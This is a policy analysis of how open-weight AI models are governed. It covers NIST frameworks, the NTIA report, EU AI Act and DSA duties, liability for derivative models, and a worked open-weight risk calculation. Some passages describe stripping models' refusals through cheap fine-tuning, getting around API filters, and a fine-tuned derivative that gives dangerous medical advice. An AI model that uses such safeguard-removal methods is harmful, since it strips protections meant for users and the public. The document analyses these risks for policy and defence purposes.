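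Few people can test both the technical and social sides of an AI system, and small organisations may not be able to afford them. Hugging Face therefore asked NIST to help experts share their work on commonly used and open-source systems, either openly or in a central repository. If 200 companies build on the same open model and each pays $5,000 for the same basic tests, they spend $1 million on results that one company could have paid $5,000 for and published. Each company would still have to test its own version.

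NIST did not include a repository in the framework, but it added risks and testing practices to the subjects it expects organisations to share more information about. This supports the aim of the request, though the framework makes no one responsible for collecting the results.

### Testing the parts before the product

Hugging Face also pointed out that developers routinely build on existing models and datasets, and make new ones for others to reuse. It wanted assessors to examine these models and datasets before anyone knows the final use, and then to examine the whole system in its setting. Suppose a speech-recognition model makes twice as many errors with one regional accent as with others. Its developer can discover this without knowing who will use the model. How much the errors matter depends on the use, since a mistake that is a nuisance in a film subtitle could be fatal in an emergency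 call.

The final framework partly meets this request. NIST added that everyone involved should manage risk in the AI systems they develop or use "as standalone or integrated components". The framework's desired outcomes include mapping the risks and benefits of every component, including third-party software and data, and monitoring any pre-trained models an organisation builds on. A pre-trained model is a finished model that someone else can adapt, like the 8-billion-parameter one.

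NIST also warns that such models can improve accuracy but make results more uncertain and harder to reproduce, and that the failures of large ones are difficult to predict. NIST lists models trained in one domain and fine-tuned for another among the risks that earlier guidance could not handle.

Even so, most of the framework depends on knowing a system's purpose. Someone who publishes a general-purpose dataset can learn from the framework that context matters, but not which tests to run before the dataset has a particular use.

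### Telling the next assessor

Hugging Face asked NIST for guidance on how the people assessing a system at different stages should communicate. The developer of a language model may know little about the business that adapts it, which may itself know little about how the model behaves.

The final text comes closest to what Hugging Face requested on this point, though it describes the problem more than it offers a solution. The draft had said only that measurements early and late in a system's life might differ. NIST added an example in which one organisation releases a pre-trained model and another puts it to a specific use. The two may see different risks, and the second may not realise that its use carries risks the first never considered.

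NIST asks developers to document the remaining risks for those who acquire a system and to tell the relevant people about incidents. It gives no format or channel for either. A supplier with a customer list can devise its own, but the publisher of an ungated model doesn't know who has the model.

### Roles and templates

Hugging Face wanted a clearer division of roles. It asked what qualifies someone as an expert tester, whether that person has to work for the developer, and who should be accountable for harmful outputs.

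The final framework describes the tasks of designers, developers, deployers, testers and others, and recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it. But it sets no qualifications for testers. NIST says that everyone involved shares responsibility, which is hard to dispute but doesn't help someone who has been harmed find the right party. The framework also doesn't describe the role of a platform that hosts other people's models, and Hugging Face hadn't asked for that. Its comments make many suggestions for NIST and developers but propose no duties for hosting platforms.

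Hugging Face also asked for optional documentation templates and advice on how much to disclose at each stage. It acknowledged that disclosure can conflict with privacy and intellectual property. The BigScience project, which was committed to open science, had published a catalogue of its training data and the test results for its BLOOM model, but a company might not be able to do the same.

NIST did not include such templates in the framework. In the draft, it had invited others to contribute them to a planned online resource centre. Templates would probably have helped less than Hugging Face hoped, because publishers leave most of the risk sections in its own model cards empty.

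### Why nobody can map every use

Under the map function, a developer works out who will use a system and what could go wrong. Hugging Face said that doing this exhaustively is "nearly impossible" for systems that people can use for both good and harm, especially language models and image generators built without a particular application in mind.

A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the laboratory with the 8-billion-parameter model considers 50 occupations, 40 tasks in each and 30 languages:

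50 × 40 × 30 = 60,000 uses

At one hour per use, the job would take one person about 30 years. It would still leave out every use nobody at the laboratory had thought of and everything people might do after fine-tuning the model.

Hugging Face proposed that public institutions name the sectors and uses that are most dangerous or most likely to be unsuitable, so that developers could start with a manageable list. NIST did not provide one because it wanted a framework that would suit any sector and use. Instead, it suggested that organisations write "profiles" applying the framework to a particular setting or technology, such as hiring or large language models, and it later published a profile for generative AI. It also tells organisations to record the risks they cannot measure, which at least makes the gaps visible.

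Several smaller requests did better:

| Subject | Draft, August 2022 | Hugging Face's comment | Final text, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to the framework | Version numbers, but no date for a review | Say how and how often updates will happen | A formal review by 2028 |
| Reviews within an organisation | Periodic reviews | Set clear timelines | Organisations should decide how often to hold reviews |
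| AI in important decisions | Organisations often use AI to make decisions "fairer and more impartial" | Do not encourage this | The passage is gone, and NIST notes that people may see AI as more objective "whether correct or not" |

### What Hugging Face told the NTIA

The framework barely addresses whether a developer should publish a model's weights. That question came up in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave related tasks to two Commerce Department agencies. The NTIA, which advises on telecommunications policy, had to study models with widely available weights, and NIST had to write guidelines for managing dangerous capabilities.

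In its answer to the NTIA, Hugging Face said that open weights can be riskier than access through an API when the attacker needs to fine-tune the model in a way the API does not allow, software can easily recognise the harmful output, and the API's safeguards withstand simple tricks. If a filter cannot distinguish a fraudulent letter from an honest one, or if anyone can easily get around it, the developer gives up little protection by publishing the weights.

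This test is useful, but an API provider can do more than it suggests. The provider may not recognise an individual fraudulent letter, but it can notice and close an account that asks for ten thousand of them.

Hugging Face also argued that a well-run platform can respond after a model is released by adding warnings, restricting downloads, steering users to safer models or removing the model, though none of these steps affects existing copies.

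The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. *Comments of TechFreedom In the Matter of Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use* (Jung, 2024) quotes the report's conclusion that the evidence was "not sufficient" either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for the future. The agency recommended weighing the marginal risks of open weights against their marginal benefits, compared with closed models and other technologies.

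### The argument over NIST AI 800-1

Four days before the NTIA's report, NIST released the first draft of its misuse guidelines, known as NIST AI 800-1. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, considered the two documents irreconcilable. He mainly objected that NIST told developers to widen access to a model only once they had adequately managed the risk of misuse, without weighing the benefits of access against that risk. He found the benefits weighed only in a footnote on the draft's last page.

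Jung also objected that open developers could not follow some of the advice. They cannot limit a published model to low-risk users or roll it back to an earlier version, and guarding against theft makes no sense for weights that anyone can download. He is right about models that are already public, but developers have good reason to guard the weights before release. Stable Diffusion, for example, leaked before Stability AI released it. Jung wanted separate guidelines for open and closed models, or at least a note of which practices applied to each.

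Mozilla had similar concerns. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a summary of its comments, Mozilla wrote that the draft assumed one organisation controls and serves the model, and that it put too much burden on everyone except the largest companies. Mozilla asked NIST to define "gradients of access", from a chat window to a local download, and to set out the risks of each.

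#### What changed in the second draft

NIST received comments from more than 70 experts and published a second draft on 15 January 2025. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists a greater emphasis on marginal risk and better support for open developers among the main changes. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

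The draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), partly supports this. NIST advises developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, and to protect its weights from unauthorised access only "if necessary". It advises testers to consider what an attacker could do with each level of access, from a limited API to the weights themselves, which is close to what Mozilla wanted. NIST also accepts that larger expected benefits can change how much risk a developer tolerates, but it did not write separate guidelines for open models.

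In the second draft, NIST also suggests that hosting platforms adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, monitor for evidence of misuse, and report it. It suggests that developers who have published weights work with the platforms to deal with versions intended for misuse. On Hugging Face, these would include altered models whose publishers advertise them for cyberattacks.

NIST also partly met Hugging Face's 2022 request to name the most dangerous uses. The draft has long appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on hacking, and it covers sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. But it applies only to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model and a small specialised model trained on virus genomes would both be outside its scope.

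The guidelines are voluntary, and it is unclear whether NIST intends to finish them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order five days after the second draft came out. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *United States of America*, lists the status from that date as "processing consultation", with no later step.

### The case for stricter treatment

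Jung would excuse open developers from some of the advice because they cannot withdraw a model after publishing it. Those who favour stricter treatment argue that, for the same reason, these developers should have to meet a higher standard before publishing, just as a manufacturer that cannot recall a product should have to test it more thoroughly before selling it.

NIST's second draft supplies much of the material for this argument. NIST notes that safeguards are often brittle, that attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release, and that a developer can do very little once the weights have spread. It therefore suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it expects in the real world, with a larger margin when the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. It also suggests offering a model through an API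 first to learn about its effects.

The NTIA's finding of insufficient evidence does not reassure those who, like Seger and colleagues, want good reason to think a highly capable model is safe before anyone publishes it.

Demanding proof of safety for every model would be unreasonable, because no developer can check all 60,000 uses in the example above, let alone the ones it hasn't imagined. It would also stop many harmless releases. The case for demanding proof is much stronger for the few most capable models, whose developers can afford to test a short list of catastrophic uses thoroughly.

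The tests of GLM-5.3 have also made the NTIA report's description of the evidence on hacking out of date, though they don't settle how much risk the model's release added.

### Open tests and the monitoring of deployed systems

In March 2025 Hugging Face (2025) sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan. The company said that NIST's framework had played a significant role in identifying important research questions, and that these questions had directly shaped its own tools for documenting and evaluating models. Most of the submission, however, is about American competitiveness and the economic value of open source, which the 2022 comments hardly mention.

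Hugging Face repeated two of its earlier requests in a new form. It asked for documentation standards that would give people who use AI in security-sensitive settings enough information to identify risks, and compared model cards to the lists of components that software makers provide. It also asked the government to support open evaluations, because outsiders can't compare or closely examine the results of developers' private tests.

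The submission doesn't discuss two drawbacks of open evaluations. Developers can train their models on published questions, and a realistic test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could be dangerous to publish. For subjects like this, a trusted outside tester with private questions is probably better than an open dataset.

NIST's most recent contribution, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system still works as intended, runs reliably, is clear to the people using it, resists attack and misuse, follows the rules and benefits society.

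One obstacle they found across all six was a lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents. In 2022, Hugging Face had asked NIST to help with much the same problem.

NIST AI 800-4, a final report published in March 2026, surveys the difficulties of monitoring AI systems but does not give instructions for doing it. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods. CAISI, the NIST centre that produced the report, has invited comments on how to support those who monitor AI systems. Open questions include how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

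Rao and colleagues also do not say who should do the monitoring. Only the company running the customer-service model can see its conversations, so the laboratory that trained the original model will learn of a failure only if that company reports it.

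## What does the law require of those who release, modify or host open models?

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the European Union has binding rules. Its AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (opening articles, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most duties fall on the "provider", who develops the model or system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the "deployer", who uses a system at work. Hosting platforms come mainly under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA).

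The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The laboratory's 8 billion parameters are a model. Once someone adds an interface for using them, as in a Space, the result is a system. Much of the uncertainty about open releases comes from cases that are hard to classify as either.

### Releasing a model

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If the laboratory trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

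6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23

The laboratory is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 53 of the AI Act normally gives such a provider four duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

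The laboratory can skip the documentation and the information for other companies if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary. According to the Act's preamble, this is because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal what data a developer used or how it complied with copyright law.

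The summary will help an author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular collection of books. It would have been much less useful to David Thiel, who found the abuse images in LAION-5B by checking individual web addresses, because a developer doesn't have to list those.

Only some downloadable models qualify for the exemption. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, and that the developer may not make money from it. A licence that is free for hobbyists but not for businesses fails this test. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also counts as making money, unless the developer uses the data only for security and gains nothing commercially. A laboratory that restricts downloads for safety reasons should therefore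 not use its list of users for sales.

#### Where the exemption ends

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 14 times as many as the laboratory used. The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

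Stopping there is understandable. Publishing a model gives outsiders some of the information they would otherwise get from its documentation, so a regulator can ask for less paperwork, but publication doesn't make the model less able to help someone attack a power station. Some of the duties still fit open releases badly, because a developer can't guard the weights after publishing them and will hear of incidents involving private copies only if somebody reports them.

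Computation is also a rough guide to danger. The Commission can classify a smaller general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it is unusually capable. But a model trained only on virus genomes would probably not count as general-purpose, because it generates neither language nor images.

The Act also exempts open-source systems, but with broader exceptions. Under the wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the exemption does not cover high-risk systems or prohibited practices. It also does not remove the Act's transparency duties, which include putting a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, sound and video. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that the grace period for systems already on the market before August 2026 ended on 2 December. Providers have to make the marking robust only as far as is technically feasible, which matters for open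 releases because users can run a model without the marking.

### Modifying a model

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

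For the laboratory's model, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Suppose the developer of the customer-service version fine-tuned it on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each and went through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 million = 7.2 × 10^17

That is a millionth of the original computation. The developer could repeat the job more than 300,000 times before reaching the threshold. To reach it in a single run, the developer would need about 5 trillion tokens of new text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider, and that those who do cross the threshold mainly have to document what they changed.

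This rule is sensible for paperwork, since a small company can't reasonably be expected to describe the training of a model it only downloaded. But the threshold measures effort, and the alterations that matter most for safety take very little. Anthropic spent roughly $4,400 on removing GLM-5.3's refusals, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train such a model. Anyone who did the same and published the result would almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold. The guidelines leave some room for case-by-case judgment, so a regulator could argue that a cheap alteration had significantly changed the systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ offers little support for that reading, since it describes the threshold as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider.

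The laboratory that developed a model keeps the legal duties for that model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a company that builds the model into a product takes on the duties for the resulting system. The laboratory can avoid its duties by explicitly excluding the EU from distribution, but this doesn't stop people in the EU from obtaining a copy.

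#### When a harmless system becomes a high-risk one

A different rule applies when someone turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for instance by using the customer-service chatbot to sort job applications. The requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. When they do, the company that changed the purpose will become the provider, and the original provider will no longer be responsible for that version.

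The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the system's original provider to give its successor enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

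The regulation also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component. Publishers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The requirement looks unworkable for an ungated model, because the laboratory doesn't know who has downloaded its weights and can hardly sign an agreement with each company that uses them to sort job applications.

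### The ban on nudification systems

The same regulation added a prohibition that has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider can also break it with a general-purpose image editor if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", getting it takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material, so a deployer who generates a nude by accident does not break it.

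The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and accepting complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also respond to known ways around their safeguards, though the preamble makes allowance for open-source developers, who can do less about this after release.

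Applied to open models, the rules seem to work out as follows:

| Case | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A Space built to undress people in photos | Illegal for its author to offer |
| A Space with a general image editor that undresses people on a plain request and has no filter | Probably illegal for its author to offer |
| The same Space with an effective filter that its author keeps up to date | Legal |
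| The weights of a general image model, without an interface | Unclear |
| A derivative fine-tuned to undress people, shared as a file | Probably illegal, with some doubt about hobbyists |
| A private person undressing a classmate's photo at home | Apparently outside the AI Act, but possibly a crime under national law |

The second row describes many of the Spaces in the AI Forensics audit. Before the ban took effect, The Next Web reported that the audit argued a ban on apps would miss the point, because tools that undress people don't need to be apps. The final wording addresses much of that criticism because it covers any system, including one with innocent uses.

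The ban is harder to apply to model files. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, written for a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) thinks it far from obvious that the ban covers the distribution of weights alone. But he regards someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to undress people as the provider of a prohibited system, who may not share the file on platforms available in the EU. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) similarly explains that anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the altered version. The ban has no computing threshold, so a person can fall far below the one-third mark for general-purpose models and still break it.

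Neither of them discusses how the AI Act defines placing a system on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A company that publishes a nudification model to attract customers plainly meets this definition. A hobbyist who uploads one for other hobbyists may not, and individuals publish most of the models on Hugging Face.

Alexandersson also writes that making such images on a home computer directly breaks the ban. That seems to be wrong, because the AI Act exempts private individuals who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Bouchaud and Semenzin point out that a separate EU directive makes it a crime to create sexual deepfakes and then make them available to the public. Someone who makes an image and keeps it may therefore break neither law, and whether the act is legal then depends on the country.

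#### Penalties and enforcement

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a business, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two, and Jarovsky explains that small and medium-sized ones face the lower. So a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, enforces it. Köver reports that the regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, could settle what counts as a significant technical modification. At present, a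 provider can't be sure whether the term covers removing a model's refusals with free software, or simply downloading a version from which somebody else has removed them.

### Hosting other people's models

The nudification ban applies to providers and deployers, not to hosts as such. Hugging Face could be a provider of tools it builds itself, but the author of a Space normally develops it and offers it under their own name. Hugging Face's main obligations for such a Space come from the DSA.

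Under the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal material that its users store as long as it doesn't know about the material and acts promptly once it does. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* describes these exemptions as fundamental to the law, which has applied in full since February 2024. The host has no general duty to search for illegal material, and searching voluntarily doesn't by itself remove its protection.

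Suppose a woman finds a model on Hugging Face that someone has trained on her photos to make nude pictures of her. The process would go roughly like this:

1. She sends the platform a notice with the model's address and the reasons she thinks it is illegal.
2. If the illegality is clear without a detailed legal examination, the platform now knows about it.
3. The platform has to remove the model promptly or it may lose its exemption from liability.
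4. It has to tell her what it decided and give the uploader its reasons for any removal.

The DSA also requires platforms above a small size to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal material. Hugging Face did not ban most of the uploaders whom journalists reported in 2025, though they may not all have posted illegal material often enough to require suspension.

The new ban strengthens such notices. A victim can now argue that the Space itself is illegal, whereas before December she might have had to show that a particular image was. A moderator could confirm this in a minute if the Space were advertised as an undressing tool. If it were a general image editor, the moderator would have to make a technical and legal judgement about whether the material is reproducible and the safeguards are adequate. A notice that included results from a test like the AI Forensics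 prototype would be much harder to dismiss than one that only alleged misuse.

#### Why the strongest duties miss Hugging Face

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises the DSA for acting only after the harm is done and for relying on victims to find the material. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal. Its more demanding duty, to assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence before anyone complains, binds only very large platforms and search engines, which are those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nvidia's figure for Hugging Face is more than 18 million people worldwide, so the platform is probably well below the threshold, even if that figure leaves out some visitors without accounts.

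The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images that were still online. Many of the others were counted because of traces in search results, or because a page placed their biography beside a link to an undressing tool. The figure of 50 therefore overstates how many members the sites currently show in fake images, but the search does show that the trade in sexual deepfakes happens largely on small sites that the strictest rules don't cover. Shultz and colleagues want hosts, app stores and payment companies to have duties of their own, and the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

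A duty based on audience size arguably makes little sense for Hugging Face. A single image editor on the site can supply pictures to many smaller sites, so the number of visitors is a poor measure of the number of victims. But the full duties for very large platforms would heavily burden a company whose users mostly publish harmless models. A narrower duty to test popular image-editing Spaces would address the known problem and cost the company much less.

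#### What became of the French referral

On 30 July 2026, Loupia reported the French High Commissioner's referral of Hugging Face. The same day, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the European Commission was examining the AI Forensics findings and had pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act. The Commission does not appear to have announced anything about the platform since.

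When the ban took effect in December, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps. It did not name Hugging Face, but we can infer little from this about whether it thinks the platform complies, because it directly supervises only very large services under the DSA. National regulators supervise the rest, normally in the country where a service has its main European establishment. If that is France for Hugging Face, the case would fall to the media regulator Arcom, which White & Case's *Online Safety Regulation* (2026) identifies as the country's DSA coordinator. Arcom also received the referral and does not appear to have announced a decision either.

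### The United States

American law is more specific than the DSA about intimate images but has almost no rules on models. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires websites that mainly carry material from their users to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act covers AI-generated images, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for handling requests. Shultz and colleagues cite the American and British 48-hour rules as an example for the EU.

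If Hugging Face counts as such a website, it would have to remove a fake nude that someone posted as a sample on a model's page, but not the model itself, which is a file of numbers rather than an image of a person. If a Space shows each picture only to the visitor who requested it, the victim would also have nothing on the site to report.

Victims could try to sue the platform, but Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish. Courts have not settled whether it protects a company whose machines generate the image. Senator Hassan wrote to Hugging Face asking who is responsible for preventing misuse of a Space. The letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, cites a 2025 legal article by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argue that those who control the infrastructure for generative AI should take reasonable steps once they learn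 of harmful activity. Their argument is a proposal for what the law should be, and neither it nor the senator's letter creates a legal duty.

Congress has not passed a law on how developers must test frontier models or when they may publish the weights. But California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when it releases the model. The act does not exempt models with open weights. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 140 times the computation in the laboratory example, so the act covers very few open models.

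### China

China regulates public AI services more closely than the publication of weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover companies that offer such services to the public in China but exempt research and development that the public cannot use. A company that runs the customer-service model for Chinese consumers would have to meet the rules on content and security. It is less clear whether the rules apply to someone who only uploads the weights to ModelScope.

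More recent Chinese advice deals with open models directly. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, recommends that developers of open-source models and the communities that use them cooperate more closely to strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and clarify who has which security obligations. These recommendations do not settle who must pay when a derivative model hurts someone, but they give the open-source community a part in managing risk, whereas the AI Act concentrates on providers and deployers.

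### Who is responsible for a harmful derivative?

Suppose a pharmacy in the EU installs the compressed laptop version of the customer-service model, and the model advises a customer to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The laboratory's original model would have refused to answer, but fine-tuning weakened the refusal without anyone noticing.

The laboratory had to have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The people who fine-tuned and compressed the model were far below the threshold for becoming providers of a general-purpose model. Nobody had notified Hugging Face of anything illegal. The pharmacy, or whoever built its chatbot, was responsible for the system, but the open-source exemption meant that the laboratory didn't have to give them the information that other providers must supply. Everyone may have complied with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which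 did not require any of them to check whether the refusals still worked after the fine-tuning and compression.

The customer could still claim compensation. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a person who substantially modifies a product liable as if they had manufactured it. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the hobbyist who compressed the model would probably not be liable. A company that published its fine-tuned version for free could be liable if a court saw that as part of its business. The customer's best chance is likely to be a claim against whoever sold the finished chatbot, although that seller may know the least about how the model was changed.

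Making the original developer pay for everything would solve the customer's problem, but AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated systems, warns against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver's summary, it argues that this would cripple free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. The argument is convincing when someone deliberately rebuilds a model for abuse, but weaker when the developer could have foreseen the problem and easily prevented it, as with an image editor that undresses people in photos when a user simply asks.

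The nudification ban distinguishes these cases by whether the harm was foreseeable and how much technical work it took to cause. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for a derivative model that gives dangerous medical advice or helps with a cyberattack. Responsibility for those harms will depend largely on national courts, contracts and how much of the model's history a victim can reconstruct, and model cards often omit that history.

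## What should a risk framework say about a system released openly?

NIST's general framework barely mentions the decision to publish a model's weights, and the law leaves most of that decision to the developer. Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* to help developers make it. In it, Tse and colleagues adapt a broader framework that Concordia AI had produced with the Shanghai AI Lab. Many steps in that broader framework depend on the developer being able to choose who uses a model, monitor what they do with it and withdraw it. Tse and colleagues replaced those steps with ones that do not require this control.

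The framework covers only general-purpose models that come close to the best models in some dangerous field, such as hacking. It excludes the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples and nearly all the models on Hugging Face.

### The six stages

1. Risk identification: the developer lists the ways in which the model could do harm, through misuse or by accident. A flaw in a popular open model can be especially damaging because many products may fail in the same way at once.
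2. Risk thresholds: it decides what would be too dangerous. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions.
3. Risk analysis: it tests the model, including altered versions, and compares it with existing tools. A model that surpasses the best closed ones needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.
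4. Risk evaluation: it puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation: it reduces the risk, mainly through measures that take effect before release or that stay in the weights, and then evaluates the model again.
6. Risk governance: it settles who is responsible, both inside the company and among the people who will alter, host and use the model.

A developer may publish the weights of a model in the green zone. A model belongs there if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the original and for the versions other people could make from it, including versions without refusals. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by offering an API first or giving access to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can't recall it, so platforms,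 defenders and governments have to respond.

### Why a download needs a lower limit

Tse and colleagues estimate risk along four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, and under what controls.
- Threat source: who or what could set off the harm. Attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tricks, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with resources like those of the model's developer.
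- Enabling capability: what the model can do without additional safeguards. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus.

A company that offers a model through an API can choose its customers, but every kind of attacker can download openly released weights. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and republish the model for people who couldn't have done it themselves. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than one offered only through an API.

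They do not express this as a formula, but a simple one shows the reasoning:

successful attacks = attempts × share that pass the provider's checks × model's success rate × share that pass society's defences

Suppose there are 200 attempts a month, the provider's checks let one in ten through, society's defences stop half of the rest, and four successful attacks a month is the most anyone will tolerate. The model's success rate could then be as high as 40%:

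200 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4

Without the provider's checks, the limit falls to 4%:

200 × 1 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 4

If society's defences improved enough to stop nine in ten attacks, the limit for the download would rise to 20%. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year can therefore be acceptable the next. Open models can help improve the defences, because defenders can run and adapt them too. But Tse and colleagues warn that this lowers the risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

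### One model released in two ways

Suppose a company has trained a large language model called Heron, which is good at finding flaws in software, and is deciding whether to host it or publish its weights. The company has set a limit of four additional break-ins a month. This number and the others in the example are invented. Writing down such a limit is uncomfortable, but a company that publishes weights without one has still accepted some level of harm.

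| Stage | Heron as a hosted service | Heron as a download |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Customers could use it to break into hospital networks | So could anyone with a copy, including altered copies the company never sees |
| Thresholds | Yellow line: more than four added break-ins a month. Red line: Heron can take over a well-defended hospital without human help | The same |
| Analysis | 200 attempts a month, of which one in ten passes the checks; 30% of those succeed | 600 attempts a month with no checks; 36% succeed once testers have removed the refusals and trained the model further |
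| Evaluation | Green | Yellow |
| Mitigation | Keep the checks up to date and ban abusers | Hold back the weights and give hospital security teams early access |
| Governance | Named staff review the logs and can switch the model off | A committee decides when to publish, and the company agrees with hosting platforms how to handle altered copies |

The hospitals' own defences stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The hosted service therefore leads to at most three break-ins a month:

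200 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3

For the download, the company has to allow for what attackers could do anyway. The best existing open-weight model, altered in the same way, succeeds in 33% of attempts. If the attackers would make the same 600 attempts with that model, publishing Heron adds nine break-ins a month:

600 × (0.36 − 0.33) × 0.5 = 9

Neither version crosses the red line. The company starts the hosted service and keeps the weights. Over the next three months, security teams use Heron to find and repair flaws in hospital software, until the hospitals' defences stop eight attacks in ten. The company repeats the calculation:

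600 × (0.36 − 0.33) × 0.2 = 3.6

This is under the limit, so the company publishes the weights. Attackers using open models will then succeed in about 43 break-ins a month, about 40 of which would have happened without Heron. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases calls for a different threshold, so that such totals don't grow unnoticed.

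A small measurement error could change this result. If the first round of tests had put the existing model at 35% instead of 33%, Heron would have appeared to add only three break-ins, and the company would have published it at once. A success rate measured over 410 independent attempts, the number in Anthropic's browser test of GLM-5.3, has a margin of error of four to five percentage points, more than twice that difference.

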